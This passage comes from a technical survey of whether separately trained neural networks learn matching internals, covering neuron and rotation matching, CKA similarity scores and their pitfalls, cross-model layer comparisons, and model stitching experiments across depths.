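| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

In the vision models, whether there is a clear barrier or none depends on the rotation. Learned matching barely changed the pairings of neurons and heads found by weight matching, and nearly all the improvement came from refining the rotation. So the one-to-one pairing of feed-forward neurons was already good enough, at least in these models, and the remaining barrier came mostly from the residual stream.

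Learned matching can only reorder a model's parts and rotate its residual stream, neither of which changes what the original models compute. In the vision models, the rotation has 32,640 free parameters, while the six blocks contain about 3.1 million weights. This leaves little room to retrain the merged model, although the procedure does choose the reorderings and rotation for their effect on the merged model's loss.

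The barrier can be zero even when some neurons have no close counterpart, because a bad match between neurons the model doesn't need won't raise the loss. Theus and colleagues also tried soft permutations, which match a neuron to a blend of several others. These often improved the model halfway between the two models, which suggests that one-to-one matching misses some of the correspondence. But a model transformed this way no longer computes exactly the same function.

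The evidence for language models is limited to one pair of GPT-2 models, each trained for five passes over a collection of books, and a barrier of 0.41 remained. These barriers are also measured across whole models, so a good fit in the early and late layers could make up for a worse one in the middle.

### Whether matching depends on depth

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) compared the layers of separately trained MultiBERTs without running any text through them. They computed the dot product of each vector in the attention and feed-forward weights with the embedding of every vocabulary item. This turns a neuron's output weights, for example, into a score for each word or part of a word.

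Such lists are comparable between seeds even though the residual streams are not. Suppose a neuron writes the vector (1, 0) and the embedding of "cat" is (0.6, 0.8), so the score for "cat" is their dot product, 0.6. If we rotate the whole model by 90 degrees, the vectors become (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), but the score is still 0.6.

Dar and colleagues took every pair of vectors from two seeds, computed the correlation between their lists, and averaged the absolute values for each pair of layers. They then looked for the one-to-one pairing of layers with the highest total. For all groups of weights, layers tended to pair with the same-numbered layer in the other seed. When they compared the raw weights without the vocabulary step, the pairing looked random. They found the same with other pairs of seeds.

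This is good evidence that separately trained BERT models arrange their layers in much the same order, in both the attention and the feed-forward weights, but it is not evidence that individual neurons match. If each of the 3,072 neurons in one layer correlated perfectly with one neuron in the other layer and not at all with the rest, the average over all pairs would be only about 0.0003. The score must therefore depend mainly on whether two layers deal with similar vocabulary overall. Pairing the layers also doesn't show how strong the agreement is, since a layer can match its counterpart only slightly better than it matches other layers.

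The available results by depth don't show that neurons match better in the middle layers. Universal neurons were least persistent just below and into the middle of GPT-2 small, the easily labelled families are mostly near the two ends of GPT-2 medium, and matched BERT neurons had average correlations of at most 0.3 in every layer. But persistence and family membership are indirect measures, so this is not enough to conclude that neurons match worst in the middle. Counting the universal neurons in each layer would be more direct, and the correlations that Gurnee and colleagues computed are enough to do it.

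## Comparing the residual stream at each depth

Individual heads and neurons often match poorly between runs, but they all write to the residual stream, so two runs could have similar streams even if their heads and neurons differ. Bali and colleagues found that the stream is more stable across seeds than the attention heads are. However, they measured the stream's stability with centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the heads' stability with the cosine similarity between attention patterns, and the two scores may not be comparable.

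### How CKA works

Suppose we give the same $n$ texts to two models and record one residual-stream vector per text at some layer. The vectors from run A form the rows of a matrix $X$ and those from run B the rows of a matrix $Y$. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Here is an example with four texts and two coordinates per run.

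| Text | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Long English question | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Short English statement | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Short German question | −1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Long German statement | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |

The first coordinate encodes the language in both runs. The second separates questions from statements in run A, but long texts from short ones in run B. The only non-zero entry of $Y^{\top}X$ is a 4, for language, while $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ each have two 4s on the diagonal. CKA is therefore $16/32=0.5$, which fits two runs that share one of their two properties.

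The CKA score stays at 0.5 if run B's vectors are all rotated together or doubled, as it should when comparing residual streams. Other linear maps can change the score, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* explains why they should. With 100 texts and 512 coordinates, some linear map will usually take one run's 100 points exactly to the other's, whatever the models have learned. A score that no linear map could change would therefore be the same for every pair of models.

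### What distorts the score

CKA gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more, so the score can change even when the runs still share the same property. In the example, tripling the language coordinate in both runs raises the score from 0.5 to 0.99, while tripling the other coordinate instead lowers it to 0.01.

Two networks can therefore get a high score for agreeing on a few strong directions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* analyzes two image networks whose last hidden layers had 64 units but only about 10 directions in common, one for each image class. In transformers, the few residual-stream coordinates with extreme values could dominate the score in the same way. A low score can also mislead, as when Csiszárik and colleagues lowered CKA with almost no loss of accuracy.

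The number of inputs matters too. If both runs produced pure random noise with $p$ coordinates of equal variance, linear CKA on $n$ inputs would come out at roughly

$$\frac{p}{n+p}.$$

With 512 coordinates, this is 0.84 for 100 inputs and 0.05 for 10,000. The value for 100 inputs is high because 100 random points in 512 dimensions all lie about equally far apart, so any two such sets have nearly the same arrangement. The problem is smaller for real activations, which vary mainly along far fewer directions than they have coordinates. With ten equally strong directions and 100 inputs, the formula gives only 0.09. Comparing activations from mismatched texts would measure the actual floor here too.

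### Diagonals and blocks in a grid of layers

A score for one pair of layers is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers often compare every layer of run A with every layer of run B and display the scores as a grid, with brighter cells for higher scores.

Suppose layer 6 of run A scores 0.90 with layer 6 of run B but only 0.50 with layers 3 and 9. If the other layers follow the same pattern, the grid has a bright diagonal. Each run then arranges the texts differently at different depths, and both runs go through these arrangements in the same order.

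If layer 6 of A and its neighbours all score 0.90 with every layer of B from 4 to 9, the grid has a bright central block. The middle layers of the two runs are alike, but the scores don't show that layer 6 in one run corresponds to layer 6 in the other. A single dominant direction that persists through the middle of both models could produce the whole block.

Some similarity between layers is inevitable, because the residual stream is a running total of the layers' updates. Suppose every layer of a model adds an equally large update that is unrelated to the other layers' updates. Within that model, the linear CKA between the stream after $i$ updates and the stream after $j$ updates, with $i<j$, is then $\sqrt{i/j}$. For layers 6 and 8, this is 0.87, even though the last two updates are unrelated to the first six.

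*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) summarizes how similar a model's layers are in one number, the effective depth, which is lower when the layers are more alike. If the updates from $L$ layers were unrelated, accumulation alone would give an effective depth of $2L/(L+1)$, which stays below 2 however deep the model is. All sixteen models in the study fell below such reference values, even when these accounted for the actual sizes of the updates. Layers within one model are thus even more alike than accumulation alone would make them.

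### Seeds of the same model

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* compared ten transformer encoders from English-to-German translation models. Each encoder had 12 sub-layers, alternating between attention and feed-forward. The researchers used 75,804 tokens to test how often each similarity score matched a sub-layer to its counterpart in another run.

In the residual stream, linear CKA identified the corresponding sub-layer 73.6% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. A version of CKA that uses distances between inputs reached 98.1% with its best setting. Most of the ten scores tested were less accurate on the residual stream than on the sub-layers' own outputs, as one would expect if adding those outputs together blurs the differences between neighbouring layers. These percentages show that the runs have their layers in the same order, but not whether the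 agreement is stronger in the middle or at the ends.

The same work shows how much the result can depend on the choice of score. On ten-layer image networks, linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, while several older scores did so 1% to 15% of the time. Earlier researchers concluded that the intermediate layers of networks trained from different random starts have little in common, perhaps partly because of the methods they used.

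Bali and colleagues applied CKA to the GPT-style models in which they had measured head stability. Using their 100 prompts, they compared the residual stream at each layer of the anchor run with the same layer of another run, just after the attention sub-layer had added its output. The stream was consistently more stable than the heads across architectures. Switching from Adam to AdamW made little difference to the stream's stability, though it had clearly made the heads more stable in the deeper models. They suggest that the training objective and the shared residual pathway push the stream towards similar representations, which would help explain why runs with different heads make similar predictions.

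They draw no conclusion about whether the stream is more or less stable in the middle layers. They also compare only corresponding layers, so the result can't show whether a layer resembles only its counterpart in another run (a diagonal in the similarity matrix) or neighboring layers as well (a block).

It's hard to say how much more stable the residual stream is than the attention heads, because CKA scores and the heads' cosine similarities are on different scales. When each run has only one coordinate, linear CKA is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.85 becomes a CKA of 0.72. Bali and colleagues used the distance-based version of CKA, which has a third scale.

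The two scores also have different floors, meaning the scores that unrelated networks would get. Unrelated heads can score well because both attend to the first token, while unrelated streams can score well because there are few inputs. Bali and colleagues don't specify whether each prompt contributes one vector or one per token. If each prompt contributes one, they had only 100 vectors, each with 512 or more coordinates, so the floor for streams could be high.

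The scores also apply to different kinds of objects. Splitting one head's function between two heads can lower head stability without changing the stream. The stream at layer 5 also contains everything from the layers below, whereas an attention pattern at layer 5 describes only what one head does there. So the raw scores alone aren't enough to conclude that the stream converges more than the heads do. To test this, one could apply CKA to both the stream and the combined output of each attention sub-layer, and measure a floor for each.

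### Different language models

The more detailed results by depth come from comparisons between different models. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compares 24 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some were instruction-tuned versions of others, but no two differed only in their random seed.

The score depends only on which texts are close together. Each model processed 2,048 web texts, and the residual stream at the last token was recorded after every layer. A text's neighbours at a given layer are the ten others with the most similar vectors, and the score is the share of these neighbours that two layers have in common. Random neighbours would give a score of about 0.005.

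For a page about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of the ten neighbours. Many of these neighbours ended by asking the reader to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama shared none of its ten neighbours with layer 10, but shared six with layer 40 of Gemma. Wolfram and Schein found no obvious feature that these later neighbours had in common.

The full grids had bright diagonals, with the best matches at roughly the same relative depth. Residual connections already make nearby layers similar, so Wolfram and Schein compared each grid with 100,000 scrambled versions built from small blocks of its own cells. Scrambling in blocks preserves the similarity between neighbours but destroys the large-scale pattern. The diagonal was significant for every pair of models (p ≤ 0.005).

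On this web text, middle layers matched their best counterparts about as well as early and late layers did. Wolfram and Schein contrast this with *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, which found more agreement in the early layers of older models. The diagonal wasn't equally sharp everywhere. Between the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B and the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the early layers corresponded almost one to one, many of Llama's middle layers corresponded to a few of Mistral's, and the late layers all resembled one another.

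The choice of text changed these results. When Wolfram and Schein used random strings of 100 characters, early and late layers were similar across models because both grouped strings by their last few characters. The middle layers differed across models, and the diagonal disappeared. When one model was given English book passages and the other was given German translations of them, a weak diagonal remained, and the middle layers were more similar to one another than to the early or late layers.

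Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, compared five different models, each with 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters, and found particularly close agreement around the middle layers. At each layer, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent features needed to describe them locally. The estimates were in the tens, far below the stream's 4,096 coordinates.

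In four of the models, the peak in intrinsic dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Shuffling the words shrank the peak considerably, and untrained models had no peak.

To compare models, Cheng and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance. For each of $N$ texts, they found its nearest neighbour in model A and looked up the rank of that neighbour in model B, where 1 is the closest. If the average rank is $\bar r$, the imbalance is

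$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2\bar r}{N}.$$

The value is near 0 when A's neighbourhoods predict B's and near 1 when they don't. With 10,000 texts in each sample, an imbalance of 0.1 corresponds to an average rank of 500.

Imbalances below 0.1 were concentrated where one model's peak layers were compared with another's, but they also occurred elsewhere, so models agree outside the peak too. The measure depends on which model is used to predict the other, and the peak layers of Pythia and OPT predicted those of other models better than the reverse. CKA gave broadly similar results.

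These results conflict less with those of Wolfram and Schein than they might seem to. Cheng and colleagues used 20-token fragments and measured where the single nearest neighbour ends up, while Wolfram and Schein measured how many of ten neighbours coincide. The peak also starts well before the middle third of most of the models. But on ordinary text, neither study found a dip in the middle like the one in head stability.

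A newer comparison, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), uses CKA to compare 14 models in 91 pairs. It divides each model's layers at the point where a probe can first predict better than chance whether the answer will be correct. This may be a better way to line up models that reach an answer at different depths, but it doesn't isolate the middle layers.

Seeds of one small model don't necessarily agree as well as larger models from different companies do. The 14-million-parameter Pythia seeds agreed less on total attention than the assorted larger models did, and the same could be true of the residual stream.

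### Whether skip connections explain the agreement

Sub-layers only add to the residual stream (a skip connection), so the token's starting vector stays in the total. Two runs might therefore have high similarity scores at every depth simply because both carry the same input forward.

This requires no learning. Even two untrained models give every occurrence of "the" the same starting vector, apart from its position, and give different words different vectors. If the starting vectors vary ten times as much as each later update, and eleven updates follow that have nothing in common between the runs, linear CKA is still

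$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+11}=0.90,$$

assuming that each contribution spreads over equally many directions of its own. If the starting vectors vary only as much as each update does, the score is $1/12=0.08$. Whether the explanation works therefore depends on how large the later updates are.

Image networks with skip connections provide some support for it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* shows that in a 62-layer network of this kind, the running totals resembled one another across layers, while activations inside the blocks did not. However, this comparison was within a single network.

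Comparisons between different language models suggest that carried-over input does not fully explain the high scores. If it were the main reason, any two layers would agree about equally well, and Wolfram and Schein's grids would have no diagonal. Models would also agree in their middle layers on random strings, since they all receive the same characters, but they don't. Cheng and colleagues found that texts which are neighbours at the peak tend to be far apart at the input, and that a text's length and words are harder to recover from the activations at the peak.

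One could test the explanation for seeds by choosing a single word at a fixed position in thousands of texts. Its starting vector would be the same in every text, so any agreement between runs would have to come from what the layers add. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* includes a comparable check on image networks, where CKA within a single class of image was similar to CKA over all images. Bali and colleagues didn't control for the input in this way, so some of the stability they found in the residual stream may come from the tokens.

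## Stitching two transformers together at a chosen layer

CKA can show that two runs represent the same texts in a similar way, but not whether one model's later layers can use the other's residual stream. Stitching tests this directly by passing the residual stream from one model into the upper blocks of the other, which then compute the prediction. Researchers have done this with separately trained image networks and with language models that differ in size or design. No published study seems to have done it at every depth with language models that differ only in their random seed. That would be the most direct test of whether middle layers converge.

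### The procedure

Suppose run A supplies the lower layers and run B the upper layers. The experiment then has six steps:

1. Freeze both models, so that none of their own weights can change.
2. Choose the layer pair, meaning the block of A to stop after and the block of B to continue from. For two seeds, the obvious choice is the same depth in both.
3. Choose what kind of map may connect them.
4. Fit the map on sample text, by direct matching or task-loss matching.
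5. Measure the stitched model's loss on text that played no part in the fitting, and subtract B's own loss on that text.
6. Repeat this at every depth, then swap A and B and do it all again.

Let $A_{\le\ell}$ be the first $\ell$ blocks of A together with its embedding, $B_{>\ell}$ the remaining blocks of B together with its output matrix, and $T$ the map. The stitched model and its penalty are

$$S_\ell=B_{>\ell}\circ T\circ A_{\le\ell},\qquad P_\ell=L(S_\ell)-L(B).$$

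Bansal and colleagues define the penalty using the best possible map of the chosen kind. In practice, fitting may not find that map, so the measured penalty can be too high. A high penalty may therefore come from a poor fit or from incompatible models, but a low one proves that a workable map exists.

In this invented example, seeds A and B of a 12-block language model have losses of 3.10 and 3.06 nats on their own.

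| Join after block | Loss with A below, B above | Penalty | Loss with B below, A above | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.11 | 0.05 | 3.14 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 3.26 | 0.20 | 3.34 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 3.14 | 0.08 | 3.16 | 0.06 |

A penalty of 0.20 nats multiplies perplexity by $e^{0.20}=1.22$. If real training runs produced these numbers, their middle layers would be the hardest to exchange. The penalty can also be negative. When Bansal and colleagues took the lower layers from an image network trained on more data, the stitched network performed better than the network that supplied the upper layers.

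### Choosing the map

The kind of map determines which differences between the models the test ignores. Four kinds are common:

| Map | What it can do to the vector | Adjustable numbers at width 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing | 0 |
| Permutation | Reorder the coordinates | 0, but it must pick one of 768! orders |
| Rotation | Turn or mirror the whole space, keeping lengths and angles | 294,528 |
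| Affine | Stretch, shrink, mix or drop directions, and add a constant | 590,592 |

Each kind of map includes the ones above it, so the lowest achievable penalty never rises down the table. Rotation is a natural choice for the residual stream because rotating the stream need not change what a transformer computes. If a rotation gives a low penalty, the upper layers can use the other run's stream after only a change of coordinates. If only an affine map works, the streams may contain much of the same information at different strengths. For example, both streams might encode whether a text is German, but one might use vectors three times as long.

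In a transformer, the same stitching map acts on each token separately, so it can't move information from one token to another. An affine map is also small compared with the models. In GPT-2 small, it has about a twelfth as many parameters as one block.

### Fitting the map

Direct matching starts by running the same text through both models and recording both residual streams at the join. Put A's vectors in the rows of a matrix $X$ and B's in the rows of $Y$, with one token per row, and subtract each column's mean. For an affine map, the aim is to find the matrix $W$ that makes $\lVert XW-Y\rVert_F^2$ as small as possible. Ordinary least squares gives the answer in one step:

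$$W=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}Y,\qquad b=\bar y-\bar x\,W,$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the means subtracted earlier. If some coordinates are nearly redundant, $X^{\top}X$ is hard to invert reliably. Ridge regression solves this by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix first.

A rotation $Q$ must also satisfy $Q^{\top}Q=I$. Because it leaves lengths unchanged,

$$\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\operatorname{tr}(Q^{\top}X^{\top}Y),$$

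and only the last term depends on $Q$. The best rotation comes from the singular value decomposition of $X^{\top}Y$, which writes it as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, with $U$ and $V$ orthogonal and $\Sigma$ diagonal. Dropping $\Sigma$ gives $Q=UV^{\top}$.

Suppose four tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) in run A, and (0, 3), (0, −3), (−2, 0) and (2, 0) in run B. Then

$$X^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&6\\-8&0\end{pmatrix},\quad Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

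The rotation correctly takes (0, 2) to (−2, 0), but it takes (1, 0) to (0, 1), which has the right direction but only a third of the right length. The least-squares map takes (1, 0) to (0, 3) and fits all four tokens exactly.

Task-loss matching ignores B's activations and adjusts the map to improve the stitched model's predictions. For a language model, it minimises

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{S}(v_i\mid v_1,\dots,v_{i-1}),$$

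where $v_i$ is the $i$th token and $p_S$ is the probability from the stitched model. Gradient descent passes the error back through B's frozen upper blocks at every step but changes only the map. This costs more than direct matching, which is why Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted their maps by squared error instead.

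Either method can give the lower penalty. Direct matching puts the most weight on whatever varies most in B's stream, even if B's upper layers make little use of it. In the convolutional networks of Csiszárik and colleagues, task-loss matching worked at layers where direct matching failed. But task-loss matching can also get stuck, as *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) shows for two large pretrained image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. With DINOv2's lower layers joined to SigLIP2 at layer 2, task-loss matching reached 25.1% accuracy, while two ways of matching features reached 49.4% and 51.4%. A simple classifier on DINOv2's own features scored 46.7%.

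The paper's explanation is that the training signal must pass through many frozen layers before it reaches the map. Fitting the map to features before training it on the task improved results a lot, especially for joins at early layers. A study comparing seeds should probably do the same, because otherwise a failure to train the map at an early layer could look like a real difference between the runs.

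### Separately initialised image networks

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to compare image networks. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues applied it to networks trained identically from different random starts. They used two networks of each of six designs, five convolutional and one vision transformer. Stitching added no more than about 3% error at any layer. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave a similar result.

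Bansal and colleagues call such pairs "stitching-connected". Researchers can replace the first network's first layer with the second's, then its first two layers, and so on, fitting a new map each time. Every network along the way still works, and the last is the second network itself. The group conjectures that almost any two networks from the same training procedure are stitching-connected, at least for natural designs and data.

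The vision transformer is the design closest to a language model, since it cuts an image into small square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. It has 12 blocks and a width of 768, the same as BERT-Base and GPT-2 small. Bansal and colleagues trained both copies on about 5 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, joined them with a 768 × 768 linear map, and tested the stitched model on CIFAR-10.

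They plotted the vision transformer's error against the depth of the join but didn't publish the values, saying only that the error stays close to that of the original models at every depth. The 3% is an upper limit for all six designs, so it doesn't show whether the middle blocks were easier or harder to swap than the rest.

Whether 3% is small depends on the original error. If a network gets 5% of images wrong, three more percentage points mean 60% more mistakes. Sorting images into ten classes also requires much less of the upper layers than choosing the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, because a vector can lose a lot of detail and still lead to the right class.

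In another experiment, they trained ResNet-18 networks on different numbers of images and joined each one's lower layers to the upper layers of a network trained on 10,000 images. The joined networks all performed about equally well when the join came after the first few layers, but when it came in the middle, performance fell quickly as the number of images used to train the lower layers decreased.

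They then trained a network on 5,000 images, froze its first three and last three layers, and trained the rest on all the images. Its accuracy was within 2% of the original's, so the middle layers most needed the extra data. If language models are similar, runs as short as those of Bali and colleagues might differ most in the middle partly because those layers had not finished learning, though no one has tested this.

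### Language models of different sizes

Chen and colleagues stitched pairs of models of different sizes from the same family. They fixed a layer in the smaller model and used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) to find the best match in the larger one. SVCCA reduces each layer's activations to their strongest directions, finds the combinations of directions that correlate best between the two layers, and averages those correlations. They paired layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 4 of Pythia-160M, layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium, and layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B with layer 33 of Gemma-2 9B.

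The first two joins are near the middle of the models, and the Gemma join is about three quarters of the way up. Chen and colleagues fitted two affine maps together, one from the small model to the large one ($T_\uparrow$) and one back ($T_\downarrow$). If $a$ and $b$ are the two models' vectors for the same token, they minimised

$$\lVert T_\uparrow a-b\rVert^2+\lVert T_\downarrow b-a\rVert^2+\alpha\left(\lVert T_\downarrow T_\uparrow a-a\rVert^2+\lVert T_\uparrow T_\downarrow b-b\rVert^2\right),$$

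with each squared length averaged over coordinates. The terms multiplied by $\alpha$ encourage each map to undo the other.

The table gives their losses on OpenWebText. The last column is the exponential of the penalty.

| Lower layers | Upper layers | Loss of the upper model alone | Loss when stitched | Penalty | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | 3.14 | 3.99 | 0.85 | 2.3 |
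| Pythia-160M | Pythia-70M | 3.60 | 4.21 | 0.61 | 1.8 |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 2.77 | 3.08 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small | 3.07 | 3.35 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | 2.36 | 3.28 | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-2 2B | 2.52 | 2.73 | 0.21 | 1.2 |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the original performance. They express the penalties as percentages of the loss, from 8.3% to 39%, which makes them look smaller than they are. For the first Pythia pair, a 27% increase in loss more than doubles the perplexity.

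They also conclude that the worse model, usually the smaller one, limits what the stitched model can do. GPT-2 small joined to GPT-2 medium fits this, with a loss of 3.08, almost exactly that of GPT-2 small alone. But in the other five cases the stitched model is clearly worse than both originals, so the join itself makes the model worse.

To help locate that loss, Chen and colleagues mapped the smaller model's vectors into the larger model's space and straight back, then ran the smaller model's remaining layers on the result. The smaller model's loss rose by less than 1% in all three families. The upward map therefore keeps nearly everything that the smaller model's own upper layers need, so the larger model's upper layers must be unable to make full use of it. The opposite round trip, from the larger model's space to the smaller and back, raised the larger model's loss more, by up to 13%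 for Gemma, as expected when a larger vector has to pass through a smaller space.

Stitching two seeds of the same model would avoid much of this difficulty, because their streams are equally wide and their abilities are similar. The penalties between sizes are therefore a poor guide to how large the penalty between seeds would be. Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to move features and steering vectors from one model to another, and they chose a single pair of layers for each pair of models, so their results don't show how the penalty changes with depth either.

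### How the penalty changes with depth

In *Generalization from Starvation*, Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024) did vary the depth at which they joined models. They used OPT and Pythia models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and fitted a linear map by task-loss matching. Two models joined at the same relative depth could still write fluent text at a range of depths, with a test loss somewhat above the average of the two originals. For instance, the lower fifth of Pythia-410M joined to the upper four-fifths of Pythia-1.4B produced a grammatical sentence about magnetic resonance imaging, though it said the images were of the heart.

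Baek and colleagues also joined layers at different depths. The embedding layer was extremely hard to connect to any other part of a model. Middle layers connected reasonably well, and results became worse towards the later layers. They interpret this as a sign that models of different sizes and designs go through similar stages, forming general concepts in the early and middle layers and turning to predicting the next token near the end.

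One of their successful combinations shows a problem with this reading. They ran layers 0 to 15 of Pythia-410M and fed the result into layer 2 of Pythia-1.4B, which ran its remaining layers. Both models have 24 layers, so the join connected the output of a layer about two thirds of the way up to the input of one near the bottom. Baek and colleagues suggest that the middle layers still contain information about individual tokens, from which the map can recreate an early representation, which is plausible because the residual stream carries its input forward. But since a middle layer can also be joined to an early one, a workable join between two middle layers doesn't show that they correspond.

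*NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed published numbers by depth. The researchers joined a 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia to RWKV, a model of similar size that, like Mamba, has no attention heads. Both models have 32 blocks, a width of 4,096 and the same tokenizer. Their developers pre-trained both on the Pile, then trained them further to follow instructions.

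Kotama and colleagues replaced the ordinary stitching layer with an adapter that encodes a vector from either model into a shared space and decodes it into the other model's space. The adapter has a nonlinear part and 268.5 million parameters, and they used the same one for every layer. They trained it to reconstruct each model's vectors and to encode the two models' vectors for the same token similarly. This training is closer to direct matching than to task-loss matching.

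As a baseline, they also sent each model's vectors through the adapter and back into the same model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores about 25%. Pythia scored 65.3% on its own, and RWKV scored 61.8%.

| Blocks below the join | RWKV into Pythia | Pythia into itself | Pythia into RWKV | RWKV into itself |
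|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.6 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| 9 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 57.3 | 59.8 |
| 17 | 48.6 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 54.8 |
| 25 | 47.0 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 52.2 |

With RWKV below Pythia, accuracy fell as the join moved up. With Pythia below RWKV, accuracy was lowest at 9 and 17 blocks and then recovered. Part of the drop comes from the joining itself. At 17 blocks, Pythia joined to itself scored 7.9 points less than Pythia alone, while RWKV joined to Pythia scored 16.7 points less. Differences in ability also affect the comparison. At the two deeper joins, RWKV's upper layers did better with Pythia's vectors than with RWKV's own vectors passed through the adapter, possibly because Pythia is the stronger model on these questions.

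The penalty also depended heavily on the text. Kotama and colleagues trained the adapter on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. With 5 blocks of Pythia below RWKV, perplexity on held-out Alpaca text was 3.85, compared with 3.42 for RWKV alone, a penalty of 0.12 nats. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity was 45.00 compared with 11.33, a penalty of 1.38 nats. An affine map fitted to other Wikipedia text reduced that penalty to 0.65 nats. A low penalty on held-out text of the same kind as the training text therefore doesn't show that a map works in general.

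These joins also worked to some extent between models whose residual streams looked unrelated, with an average linear CKA of only 0.05 at matching depths.

### Why the direction matters

Swapping which model supplies the later layers can change the result even when the two models perform about equally well. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found this in small language models with three or four layers. Some used GELU in their feed-forward neurons, while others used SoLU, which shrinks small values and amplifies large ones and is meant to make neurons easier to interpret. The researchers joined the models' residual streams with a linear map fitted by task-loss matching on text from the Pile.

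At every stitching layer, putting SoLU layers below GELU layers gave a higher loss than putting GELU layers below SoLU layers. Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces how much information the hidden layers can hold, so that GELU layers can supply what SoLU layers need but not the other way round.

Brown and colleagues also joined each model to itself, where the ideal map is the identity and the penalty should be zero. The SoLU models came closer to zero than the GELU models, which suggests that maps are easier to train with SoLU. Both mixed combinations had higher penalties than a GELU model joined to itself, so they conclude that difficulty in training the map can't be the whole explanation.

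It could still explain part of the asymmetry. The better mixed combination has SoLU layers on top, and gradients must pass through the top layers to reach the map. If SoLU layers are easier to train through, that combination would have a lower loss even if both models' lower layers held equally useful information. A fairer comparison would subtract from each mixed penalty the penalty of the upper model joined to itself.

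For two seeds of one model, there is no reason to expect either stitching direction to work better on average. Measuring both is still useful because a large gap for a particular pair would mean that one run had learned something the other had not, or that one of the fits had failed.

### Joining models without fitting a map

Dar and colleagues avoided training a map by using the same kind of vocabulary scores with which they compared the MultiBERTs. If two models share a tokenizer, a vector $v$ from model A has the scores $vE_A$, where $E_A$ is that model's embedding matrix. The pseudo-inverse $E_B^{+}$ of the other model's embedding matrix then finds the vector in model B whose scores come closest to these. The complete map is

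$$v\mapsto v\,E_AE_B^{+}.$$

If B were an exact copy of A with its residual stream rotated, this formula would recover the rotation. The formula uses no activations, so it can't adapt to the task.

Dar and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 medium and the smaller GPT-2. They first trained the top three layers of the smaller model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then fed those layers converted vectors from GPT-2 medium. Three of 11 attempts with different random seeds scored clearly above the 50% expected by chance, reaching about 70%. All three used vectors from GPT-2 medium's top layers.

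This is weak evidence that the models share a vocabulary-based space, and we can infer little from it about the middle layers. A map built from the vocabulary is most likely to work near the top of a model, because the output matrix soon turns the vectors there into scores for vocabulary items. The eight failures don't show that the models are incompatible, since a fitted map might have worked.

Joining two models without a map between them works well when both come from the same pre-training run. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, combined the lower layers of a base language model with the upper layers of its post-trained version, or the reverse, and passed the residual stream across unchanged. Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so the coordinates keep their meaning. Laubrock checked this with CKA and with the perplexity of each combined model on 40 texts.

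Another check used the two extreme joins, where one version supplies either only the embedding or all the layers, which should behave almost exactly like one of the intact versions. On a score for how well a model's answers distinguish two kinds of text, the joins differed from the matching intact version by at most 0.05 in 15 of 16 cases and by 0.12 in the other. Laubrock used the joins to find which layers hold the changes from post-training, so they combine two stages of one training run.

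Brown and colleagues did something similar with copies of a single pre-trained BERT that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary examples, but on harder ones some relied on grammar and others on which words the sentences shared. They took the ten best and ten worst copies on the harder examples and joined every pair with no map. Joins in the early layers barely reduced accuracy. Beyond about three quarters of the way up, joins between the two groups reduced accuracy a lot, while joins within a group still barely reduced it.

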